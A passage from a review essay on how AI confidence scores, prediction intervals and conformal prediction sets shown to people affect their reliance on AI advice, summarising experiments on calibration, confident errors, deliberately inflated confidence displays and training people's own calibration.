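The puzzles also came in a fixed order, and each puzzle had the same label for everyone, so differences between puzzles could look like effects of confidence. The results show some sign of this. Overreliance was lower with medium confidence (odds of 0.07) than with low confidence, although one would expect it to be between the levels for low and high confidence. Still, only very large differences in difficulty could explain a jump in underreliance from about 35% to 86%.

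Participants rated the AI's help only slightly more useful on matched puzzles than on mismatched ones (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). They rated it much more useful when the AI showed high confidence than when it showed low confidence (2.48 against 1.87). A company that tuned its display to user ratings would therefore have an incentive to make its AI sound confident.

### Do people notice?

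Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested something closer to the usual meaning of calibration. They asked 126 people to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. On their own, participants were right about 65% of the time. The scripted AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42, but its confidence scores averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants did ten practice cases and 30 main cases, all without feedback.

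After the practice, Li and colleagues asked participants whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose correctly, which is no better than picking one of the three answers at random. Most thought the scores were about right. Their trust in the AI did not differ significantly between groups either. (AI agents that overrate their own chance of finishing a task may be just as hard to catch out.)

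In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers also told participants during the practice which kind of AI they had, showed them whether each final answer was right, and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now identified the problem. The table combines the two experiments.

| AI's average confidence | Help in practice? | Switched to the AI's answer | Overreliance | Switches to a right answer (of 21 possible) | Gain in accuracy (points) |
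|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 30% | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 32% | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 70% | No | 57% | 28% | 5.7 | 11.9 |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 29% | 5.7 | 12.5 |
| 80% | No | 70% | 41% | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 32% | 4.1 | 8.0 |

Li and colleagues' "disuse" rate counts every right recommendation that people didn't switch to, including those they already agreed with. The 73% they report for the well-calibrated AI in the first experiment therefore overstates underreliance, so the table gives the number of switches to a right answer, calculated from that rate. The paper doesn't make clear what the overreliance rate (its "misuse" rate) is a percentage of, so only the differences between groups mean much.

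When people had no help, underconfidence and overconfidence each reduced the gain from using the AI by about five percentage points. Underconfidence led people to miss about two right answers each that they would otherwise have picked up from the AI. Overconfidence made them switch answers more often, but they made no more switches to right answers than people with the well-calibrated AI, so nearly all of the extra switches seem to have been to wrong ones.

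Telling people that the AI was overconfident reduced overreliance from 41% to 32%. But they also switched to right answers less often, and the final gain in accuracy hardly changed. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were as accurate as before. Trust also fell among people who were told that their AI was underconfident. They had good reason to accept more of its answers, since an answer with a confidence score of 60% was more than 60% likely to be right, but their behaviour didn't change significantly. People seem to have taken inaccurate confidence scores as a sign of a worse AI.

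The warning may have made this worse. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that displays 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who took the example literally would have discounted the scores too heavily. Participants also received the warning together with feedback, so we can't tell from the experiment which lowered trust. And because the comparison is between two separate experiments, the groups may have differed in other ways. Li and colleagues still favour telling people about miscalibration, but they argue that designers must then find a way to restore trust in the predictions. Recalibrating the scores would avoid the problem.

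### After a run of confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which each participant saw 60 questions with an AI's answer and confidence score. For each question, participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result, so they could see when the AI had been confident but wrong. The questions rested on made-up premises, so the confidence score was the only real clue to whether an answer was right.

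The simulated AI was normally right 70% of the time, with confidence scores between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. One group saw only questions that followed this pattern. Another saw ten of these normal questions, then five wrong answers with confidence scores of 70% or more, and then 45 normal questions. Each group seems to have had about 30 people.

The five confident errors lowered the average bet from 7 cents to 5 and the share of correct judgements from 89% to 78%. Five right answers with confidence scores of only 10% to 40% reduced bets less, but lowered later earnings almost as much. People went on to earn 5.2 cents per question if they had seen no misleading scores, 4.2 after the underconfident answers and 4.0 after the overconfident ones.

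Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. A single one had no clear effect on bets. With larger numbers, people's judgements recovered to some extent but their bets did not:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
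| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

By the end, people who had seen the AI make five confident errors could interpret its confidence scores nearly as well as people who had seen none, but they still bet less. Their caution cost them money, because someone who is right 90% of the time and wins or loses the amount they bet earns the most on average by betting the full 10 cents every time.

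Confident errors on one type of question also lowered bets on another type. When the researchers mixed trivia and maths questions and put the errors in only one type, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other.

Some of this caution was reasonable. Five confident errors in a row, early on, are good evidence that something is broken, and nobody told participants that it had been fixed. Sessions also averaged less than seven minutes, so "slow recovery" here means slow over a few dozen questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction. The bets measure how much people trusted their own reading of the score. They aren't a direct measure of acceptance, since a person could bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong.

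### The case for exaggerating

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, observe that people give advice too little weight. Their participants changed their response only about half the time after seeing advice, even though the researchers had told them it was about 80% accurate. If people discount the AI's confidence, displaying inflated confidence might compensate.

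To simplify their reasoning, suppose people adopt the AI's answer only when its confidence is at least ten points higher than their own. Someone who is 65% sure will then stick with their own answer against an AI that is 72% sure, even though the AI is more likely to be right. If the display shows 76% instead, they switch, so the exaggeration cancels out their bias. If people overrate the AI's advice, the same logic can justify showing less confidence than the AI really has. When the AI is barely better than a coin toss, the score is best left unchanged under this simplified model, because a confident display would do more harm than good.

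To put this into practice, Vodrahalli and colleagues collected responses from 246 people on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. The "AI" advice was the average response of an earlier group of people, and it was roughly calibrated. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict how people would react to advice and then searched for the display that would lead to the best final answers. They considered displays of the form

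shown confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(αA + β))

where A is the logarithm of the odds that the AI's preferred answer is right. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's real confidence. Raising β lifts every score, including the lowest. With α = 1 and β = 1, for instance, a real 60% appears as 80%, and a real 80% appears as 92%. The AI's preferred answer never changes. The search settled on a large β, so that even weak recommendations looked fairly confident.

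Vodrahalli and colleagues then tested the exaggerated display against the honest one with 50 new people on each task. The exaggerated display raised participants' accuracy and their confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks. When the test was repeated with British participants on two of the tasks, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Across the American and British data, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

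So exaggeration can work, but the accuracy figures suggest why it worked here. The advice was better than the people on every task: 90% against 64% for paintings, 88% against 71% for cities, and 78% against 73% and 70% for sarcasm and incomes. When a person and an AI disagree on a question with two answers, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the AI is the one who is right in this share of disagreements:

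AI accuracy × human error rate ÷ (AI accuracy × human error rate + human accuracy × AI error rate)

For paintings, the AI is right in 84% of disagreements, so persuading someone to give way in one more disagreement adds 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 right answers on average. For incomes, the AI is right in 60% of disagreements and the gain is 0.21. If an AI is right 60% of the time overall and a person 70%, the AI is right in 39% of their disagreements, and each extra concession loses 0.22 right answers on average. These calculations assume that the AI and the person make errors independently. Real errors aren't independent, since some questions are hard for everyone, but exaggerated confidence still helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and hurts when it is less accurate.

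Another experiment in the paper supports the same conclusion. About 100 people dated paintings with one of four displays, two of which replaced the AI's confidence with a constant. Always showing high confidence worked about as well as the optimised exaggeration. After adjustment for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with the high constant and 28.5 with the exaggeration, compared with 19.0 with unmodified scores. Each group had only 23 to 28 people, so small differences mean little. But a constant score can't have helped anyone work out which recommendations were wrong, so it must have raised accuracy by making people accept more of them. Accepting every recommendation would have given people about 90% accuracy, compared with the 83% they reached with the exaggerated display.

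This probably also explains why overconfidence helped in these experiments and hurt in Li and colleagues' study. The city-photograph AI was only about five points more accurate than its users. Accurate confidence scores raised those users' accuracy from roughly 65% to 77%, above the AI's own 70%. They were judging which recommendations to accept with some success, and inflated scores made this harder. The people dating paintings were still much less accurate than they would have been if they had always followed the AI, so a push towards accepting its recommendations helped them.

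An exaggerated confidence score misinforms the decision-maker. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI in their experiments can mislead users and that their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. The harm is practical because people use confidence scores for more than choosing between two answers. For example, a doctor might order a second test whenever the AI's chance of error is above 10%. If the AI is 80% likely to be right but displays 92% confidence, its chance of error appears to be 8% instead of 20%, and the doctor skips the test. The display also inflates confidence equally for everyone, so it pushes people who already give the AI the right weight to give it too much.

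The benefit of exaggerating confidence is also fragile, because designers have to set the amount of exaggeration in advance, using data on the AI's past accuracy. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' own simulations, the improvement in final accuracy shrank from 3.1 points with advice that was 85% accurate to 1.9 at 79% and 0.7 at 75%. An AI's accuracy can easily fall that much on unfamiliar cases, and a display that makes every recommendation look confident would hide the decline from the people best placed to catch it. The weak image classifier in Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' experiment may be an example of the harm this can do.

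Finally, Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions, so their participants couldn't discover that the confident advice was sometimes wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results because the earlier work didn't study how people react over time. In ordinary use, many people would eventually find out. Inflating the displayed confidence produces more errors shown with high confidence, and in the betting game a handful of those was enough to make people wary of every score that followed.

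## How do people's own judgement and confidence change the effect?

A person who disagrees with an AI can compare its confidence with their own. If both are well calibrated and the person has nothing else to go on, they should usually choose the more confident answer. But someone who feels 85% sure and is right only 65% of the time will overrule an AI that is 75% sure. This can happen even when the AI's 75% is accurate, so improving the AI's score can't prevent the mistake.

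### Calibrating the person

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments for *Are You Really Sure?*, using the same income-guessing task as Zhang and colleagues. In the first, 94 people judged the incomes of 20 strangers. For each stranger, they gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final choice. Fifty of them also saw the AI's confidence score. These scores matched the AI's accuracy. They averaged 60% in ten cases, where the AI got six right, and 90% in the other ten, where it got nine right.

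Showing the AI's confidence score reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. It had no detectable effect on accuracy or on how well calibrated people's own confidence was. Ma and colleagues suggest that seeing the score reminded people that the AI was uncertain, so they relied on it less in general. Relying on it less in general is a poor strategy when three quarters of its recommendations are right.

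People with badly calibrated confidence were more prone to both underreliance and overreliance on the AI. Their expected calibration error correlated at 0.40 with underreliance and 0.34 with overreliance. Differences in skill could produce much of this correlation, so it doesn't establish that correcting people's confidence would correct their reliance. Ma and colleagues count a wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had chosen that answer before seeing the advice. Someone who is bad at guessing incomes will therefore do worse on both reliance measures, and also on calibration if they feel as sure as everyone else.

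In the second experiment, Ma and colleagues tried to change people's confidence directly. They had 241 people guess incomes without an AI. A control group of 62 used no special method, and the others used one of three:

| Method | What people did | Calibration compared with control | Accuracy compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite (57 people) | Named features that favoured the other answer, and the likeliest reason for being wrong | Better | Higher |
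| Betting (67 people) | Staked up to 10 coins on each answer | No clear difference | Higher |
| Feedback (55 people) | First did 20 extra cases, learning after each one whether they had been right and over- or underconfident | Better | Higher |

People found thinking of the opposite more complex and mentally demanding than the other methods. Feedback didn't have this drawback, but it takes extra time and needs cases with known answers. The control group rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the thinking and feedback groups rated theirs, although the control group's confidence was the worst calibrated.

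Ma and colleagues suspect that losing coins didn't motivate people enough, since ten coins were worth only five cents. But higher stakes might not have helped, because betting the maximum pays best at any confidence above 50%, as in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game. People therefore had no financial reason to distinguish 60% confidence from 90%.

In the third experiment, which included the AI again, 57 of 117 people went through the feedback session first and the other 60 did only a few demonstration cases. Everyone then saw the AI's answers and confidence scores. When they disagreed with the AI, people who had received feedback sided more often with whichever party was more confident. They underrelied on the AI less than the other group did, and their final accuracy was higher than both the other group's and the AI's 75%. Overreliance didn't differ significantly between the groups.

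I would be cautious about crediting better use of the AI for this gain.

People who had received feedback were already right 78% of the time before they saw any advice, and the advice did not raise that figure significantly. When people initially disagreed with the AI, the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. The feedback group had done 20 more cases with the answers supplied, so ordinary practice could explain why their first answers were better.

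Siding with the more confident party also causes errors when the AI's confidence is misleading. The feedback group made fewer errors when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but more errors when it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Even the well-calibrated AI in the first experiment produced seven misleading cases in 20: six right answers with low confidence scores and one wrong answer with a high score.

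### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

Comparing a person's confidence with the AI's is useful only if the two carry separate information. In another income-guessing experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. Their 270 participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, while people working alone were right 64% of the time. Participants always stated their own confidence before seeing the AI's, so any influence had to come from earlier cases.

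Li and colleagues found that the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when people worked with the AI. In the last 40 cases, which people judged without the AI, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. This lasting effect was 0.41 standard deviations for the half of participants who were not told after each case whether they had been right, and was not statistically detectable for the half who were. The gap narrowed by a similar amount whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision or decided while people watched, with no significant difference between these roles. The study took place in one session, so it is unknown whether the effect would last until the next day.

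While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so drifting towards the AI's 80% took their confidence further from their real accuracy. In the first 40 cases, more confident people were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but Li and colleagues found no significant relation between confidence and accuracy in the later cases.

Among people who received advice, those with worse calibration ended up less accurate. They missed more of the AI's right answers but also adopted fewer of its wrong ones. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that worse calibration went with more overreliance. The results probably differ because the studies define overreliance differently. Li and colleagues count it only when someone gives up a right answer for a wrong one, and overconfident people seldom give up their answers.

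The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, and every AI had the same average confidence. People might therefore have become more confident because the task grew familiar. Li and colleagues reply that some people who had been more confident than the AI became less so. But people who report unusually high confidence in one round tend to report lower confidence in the next anyway. Adding a second AI with an average confidence of 60% would be a better test. Familiarity should raise people's confidence with either AI, but if their confidence moves towards the AI's, many people should become less confident when working with the second one.

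*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) found a similar tendency to copy the AI. In the first study, 128 people guessed 20 incomes and received feedback on their answers and their confidence. About 91% were overconfident and one person was underconfident. In the second study, 159 people had the same kind of training and then judged 20 more cases. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's advice after giving an answer, and a third received AI help tailored to how well calibrated they were.

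People without an AI did not improve in accuracy or calibration after the training. This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. Ma and colleagues compared trained people with untrained ones, whereas Cau and Spano compared people's performance during training with their performance afterwards, which would miss anything learned early in the training.

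Both kinds of AI assistance raised accuracy, and advice given after a person's first answer also improved calibration. Cau and Spano attribute these gains to people adopting the AI's answers and confidence without assessing them critically. Someone who repeats a well-calibrated AI's confidence level will look well calibrated too, without learning anything about their own ability.

### Why a calibrated score may not be enough

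Even a perfectly calibrated AI confidence score can be hard to combine with one's own confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved this for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. The person and the AI each have some confidence that the answer is yes. The paper calls a decision-maker rational if higher confidence on either side never turns their yes into a no. It shows that in some situations no decision-maker who is rational in this sense can make the best decisions.

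The simplest example in their proof has six equally common kinds of case. With numbers filled in for illustration, the true chance that the answer is yes could be:

| Person's confidence in yes | AI shows 40% | AI shows 50% | AI shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | no such cases | no such cases |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | no such cases |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For example, when its confidence is 50%, the answer is yes 80% of the time in half the cases and 20% of the time in the other half, which averages 50%. The person's confidence is informative too, because the answer is yes in 20% of cases where it is low, 50% where it is medium and 60% where it is high. Someone who uses only the AI's confidence or only the person's can make the right decision at most 60% of the time.

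The best way to use both the person's confidence and the AI's is to say yes in the three cells marked 80% and no in the other three, which makes 80% of decisions right. But when the AI shows 50%, this means saying yes with medium confidence and no with high confidence, which a rational decision-maker would never do. Their best option is to also say yes in the high-confidence, 50% cell, which makes (5 × 80 + 20) ÷ 6 = 70% of decisions right.

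The missing property is alignment. Take any two groups of cases in which the person and the AI are both at least as confident of a yes in the second group as in the first. The AI's confidence is aligned with the person's if yes is then at least as common in the second group. The maximum alignment error is the worst violation of this:

maximum alignment error = largest value of P(yes | h, b) − P(yes | h′, b′), where h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

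Here h and h′ are levels of the person's confidence, and b and b′ are levels of the AI's. In the table, the error is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. If there are no violations, some rational rule always achieves the best result possible with the two confidences.

Designers can produce alignment by calibrating the AI's score separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the display would replace 50% with 80% when the person has medium confidence and with 20% when they have high confidence. This method requires that people state their confidence first and that designers have enough past cases at each confidence level. It also changes the person's role, because if the adjustment is exact, the new score already accounts for their confidence, and following it is the best they can do with the two numbers.

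Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the problem in data that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected from 471 Americans on four tasks. People with AI advice discriminated better than the AI alone only on the city photographs, where there was just one violation of alignment. But there were only four tasks, and they differed in more than alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that these data can't show that better alignment improves decisions on the same task.

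### A card game with a calibrated AI

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people to play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the AI's estimate of the chance that the card was red, and could change their guess.

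The AI was perfectly calibrated, and the researchers varied alignment by changing which cards they showed. In the misaligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the AI's estimate implied, they made black cards more likely to appear among the 21 shown, and vice versa. In two better-aligned groups, they did the opposite or added no bias. Each group had about 100 players.

After a bad first guess, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misaligned group. The cards in the misaligned group pulled players towards the AI's estimate from the start, so the AI disagreed with them less often and had fewer chances to correct them. This probably explains some of the difference.

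A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its cards were chosen in the same way as the misaligned group's, but the researchers had adjusted the AI estimates using data from 302 other players. The adjustment cut the maximum alignment error from 20 points to 12. It raised the share of rounds in which players ended on the better colour by about two percentage points, and the evidence was strong only for rounds in which their first guess had already been good. Adjusting the score to fit people's confidence therefore seems to help, but the benefit in this game was very small.

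The card game also doesn't confirm that the limit in the 2023 proof matters much in practice. The best rational rule would have done almost equally well in every group, so the large differences between groups must have come from how players used their information.

Alignment may also affect how quickly people can learn when to trust an AI. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) analyse a learner who finds out the right answer after each decision. They measure how much payoff the learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. Suppose the person uses H levels of confidence and the AI uses B. Without alignment, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), because each combination of levels may need its own decision. With perfect alignment, a learner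 can keep the loss to the order of √(H × T × log T), because they need only one cut-off on the AI's confidence for each level of their own.

Four levels for the person and 12 for the AI make 48 combinations to learn about, but only four cut-offs. A typical experiment has 30 cases, too few to show anyone all 48 combinations. However, the proofs describe what a learning algorithm can achieve, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues don't claim that people learn the same way.

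### Thinking before seeing the advice

People can compare their own judgement with the AI's only if they have formed one. When advice appears immediately, they may anchor on it and never consider the case independently. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs intended to prevent this with 199 people making decisions about nutrition. The first asked people for their own decision before showing the AI's, the second made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only if they asked.

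Overall, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also smaller for people with a low need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy mentally demanding activities less. These people may be the most inclined to accept advice without checking it.

Need for cognition did not have the same benefit in the more recent experiment by Cau and Spano. People who scored high on it thought better of their own abilities but were not more accurate. Those who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh evidence against a favoured belief, were more accurate, agreed with the AI more and rejected fewer of its correct recommendations.

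Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't guarantee that people will weigh it carefully. Cau and Spano's participants answered first and still, in the researchers' view, agreed with the AI too readily. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who received advice switched to the AI's answer in about 62% of the cases where they had first disagreed. That may have been sensible, because the AI was right 80% of the time and people alone only 64%. If their errors were independent, the AI would have been right in about 69% of the disagreements. On a task like this, it makes sense to defer often, even after thinking hard. Thinking first should help more where people know things that the AI doesn't.

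Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed already include this safeguard, so tools that show their recommendation immediately may produce more overreliance than those experiments suggest.

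## Do ranges, sets of options and charts work better than a single number?

A confidence percentage is compact but leaves out information such as how far off a predicted price might be or which other diagnoses are plausible. Ranges and lists of options can show some of this. In experiments so far, showing the same information in a different visual format has done little to improve people's decisions, but short lists of options have helped people choose among many possible answers. Long lists helped mainly when the AI's first choice was usually wrong.

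| Format | What it adds to a single score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Range | How far off a predicted number might be | Which values in the range are likeliest |
| Distribution | The chance of any outcome the reader cares about | Little, but it takes longer to read |
| Frequency ("7 in 10 cases like this") | A reminder that the score describes a group of similar cases | Nothing |
| Category or colour | Nothing, but it is quick to read | Differences within a category |
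| Prediction set | The names of the other plausible options | How likely each option is |

### Ranges around a number

A confidence score makes sense only for recommendations that are either right or wrong. If an AI predicts that a roof repair will cost $4,000, the chance that the bill comes to exactly $4,000 is close to zero. A prediction interval is more useful here because it gives a range that should contain the true value in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

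The same $4,000 prediction could come with an interval of $3,700 to $4,300 or one of $2,500 to $8,000, and a homeowner with $5,000 to spend should treat these very differently. But the wider interval doesn't show how likely the bill is to exceed $5,000. Designers can show this by drawing the distribution as a curve or as a dotplot, for example with 20 dots that each stand for a 5% chance. If four dots lie above $5,000, the chance of going over budget is 20%.

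Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, cite weather forecasting studies in which people made better decisions with a well-calibrated chance of rain than with a plain forecast of rain or no rain. They found the evidence on AI weaker, because earlier studies, such as one by Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), had mostly used qualitative or subjective measures and had often not established that the displayed uncertainty was well calibrated.

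Marusich and colleagues ran two large experiments using yes-or-no questions instead of numerical predictions. In the first, 445 people each judged 40 cases from one of three sets of records, deciding whether someone had a high income, was a good credit risk, or would pass a course. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a chart of its probability. Seeing the prediction raised accuracy a lot, and adding the chart raised it a little further (p = 0.049). The paper doesn't report acceptance of right and wrong predictions separately.

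The second experiment tested four charts on 600 people. Two showed a single probability and two showed a spread of probabilities, with one of each type drawn as a needle on a dial and the other as a dotplot. To get the spread, the researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and ran the model on all of them. Neither showing the spread (p = 0.60) nor the chart style (p = 0.69) made a detectable difference to accuracy.

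This isn't surprising for a yes-or-no question. Suppose an AI estimates a 70% chance that a borrower will default. "Default" is the better guess whether the range is 65% to 75% or 50% to 90%. The range would matter to someone who could ask for more documents before deciding, but participants didn't have that option. So we can learn little from this result about intervals around prices or delivery dates, where the width of the range can change the best decision.

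The small benefit of the first chart may also be hard to reproduce in ordinary use. Marusich and colleagues checked the quality of their uncertainty estimates against the known answers, which a working system doesn't have for new cases. Even with these checked estimates, only seven of the 148 people who saw the chart did better than the AI.

### Chance and ignorance

The width of a range doesn't show why the AI's prediction is uncertain. A prediction of a patient's medical bills for next year is uncertain partly because nobody can foresee accidents, and more data won't change that. It may also be uncertain because the training data included few similar patients, in which case more data would help. Researchers call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic.

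For a simple bet on one outcome, only the total uncertainty matters. The source of the uncertainty matters when the decision-maker can respond to it. Gaps in the model's knowledge are a good reason to overrule the AI or ask a specialist, because a doctor who has treated many patients with a rare disease, for example, may know what the model is missing. Overruling the AI because of chance is pointless if nobody can predict better, so the sensible response is to prepare for several outcomes, for example by keeping more money in reserve.

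*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) explores how people rely on AI advice under these two kinds of uncertainty. In a related experiment, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (*Layers of Uncertainty*, 2025) asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with help from an AI. Compared with a prediction shown alone, high uncertainty of either kind lowered trust and low uncertainty raised it. Uncertainty from chance had the stronger effect.

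If the displays showed equal amounts of the two kinds of uncertainty, it would have been more useful for people to be warier of ignorance than of the other kind, because a human might be able to fix it. But these participants may have had no special knowledge to contribute, in which case they had no reason to be warier of it. Lower trust also doesn't necessarily mean that people rejected predictions, whether right or wrong. A display that separates the two kinds of uncertainty probably also needs to suggest what to do about each.

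### The same percentage in another form

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared several ways to show the same score. Fifty people without medical training judged whether each of 15 photographs of skin showed cancer or something benign. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice, without being told whether they were correct. On their own, they were right 53% of the time, largely because they suspected cancer too often. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 images.

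One group saw no confidence score, one saw the model's raw percentage, and one saw a percentage the researchers had corrected to improve its calibration. A fourth saw the corrected score as a frequency. For an image with 72% confidence, this group read that the AI would label 72 of 100 similar images benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

| Display | Did people switch more when the AI was more confident? | Switched to wrong advice after disagreeing with it |
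|---|---|---|
| No score | No clear relation | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | No clear relation | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Corrected percentage | No clear relation | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Frequency | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

People with the frequency display used the score more sensibly, but they still accepted a lot of wrong advice. The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. Across all four groups, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its advice in 154 of 289 cases when it was right and in 46 of 86 cases when it was wrong. Both rates are 53%, so people were no more likely to switch when the advice was right.

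The AI's confidence scores partly explain this. Its raw confidence was 94% and 82% on two of its three errors, so anyone who relied closely on confidence would have accepted both. A clearer format does not make the score better at separating correct recommendations from wrong ones.

The frequency result needs a larger test because each group had only about a dozen people. The analysis also appears to treat each person's repeated decisions as independent, and finding a clear relation in one group but not the others doesn't establish that the groups differ. Still, the result fits the income-guessing experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, where the score was also a frequency and people responded to it. Cao and colleagues' participants didn't report understanding the frequency display better than the percentages, so the format users say is clearest may not be the one they use best.

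Colours and categories convey less information than percentages and frequencies, as with the traffic lights in the customer-email experiment. But colour can add information to a medical scan by marking where the model is unsure, as in the uncertainty maps researchers have shown to physicians.

### How to build a prediction set

When there are many possible answers, an AI can list several instead of recommending one. The simplest list is the model's top three choices every time, but a list of fixed length doesn't show when the model is unsure. Conformal prediction is a method for making the length vary while keeping a promise about how often the list contains the right answer. For a promise of 90%, a designer could proceed as follows:

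1. Take 19 past cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Score each case as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.30. If it gave it only 5%, the score is 0.95.
3. Sort the scores and use the 18th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, list every option whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

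Suppose the model gives a chest X-ray 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 10% for a collapsed lung and 5% for something else. If the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%, it contains pneumonia and heart failure. If pneumonia gets 96%, the set contains only pneumonia, and if the probabilities are 30%, 27%, 23% and 20%, it contains all four options. This simple rule can also produce an empty set when the model is very unsure. For example, if ten diagnoses get 10% each, none reaches 15%.

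The 18th score is the right one because of a simple argument about ranks. If the new case is like the past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places among the 19 old scores and itself. It will be no higher than the 18th smallest old score at least 18 times in 20, or 90% of the time, and whenever this happens the true answer is in the set. With n past cases and an accepted error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

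k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, or even the model to be good. A bad model simply produces long sets.

The guarantee holds on average, both over many new cases drawn in the same way as the past ones and over the past cases the designer could have collected. With only 19 past cases, there is about a one-in-twelve chance of getting a threshold whose sets contain the right answer less than 80% of the time. Designers therefore use hundreds or thousands.

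The guarantee also doesn't apply to each individual case. If 80% of patients are easy to diagnose and their sets contain the right answer 97.5% of the time, the sets for the other 20% need to contain it only 60% of the time for the average to reach 90%. A doctor whose patient is hard to diagnose could easily think the 90% applies to that patient. The guarantee also no longer holds if new cases stop resembling the old ones, as happens when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat a different population.

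A prediction set also doesn't determine the best decision on its own. With calibrated probabilities, a doctor can work out which treatment has the best expected result. The set "pneumonia, heart failure" could reflect probabilities of 75% and 20%, or of 48% and 47%, which may call for different actions. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues more generally that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined, and that people could reasonably follow several strategies.

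### Short sets and long ones

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from sets of options that vary in length. They gave 450 people one of three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. Each task had 10 or 20 possible answers. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw the model's top three options, and a third saw a prediction set from a refined version of conformal prediction that favours short sets. Participants learned the right answer after each case.

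The researchers matched the prediction sets and the top-three lists so that both contained the right answer about equally often. The prediction sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 options. On every task, people were more accurate with the sets than with the top three, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The sets' advantage over no help was larger. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the top three.

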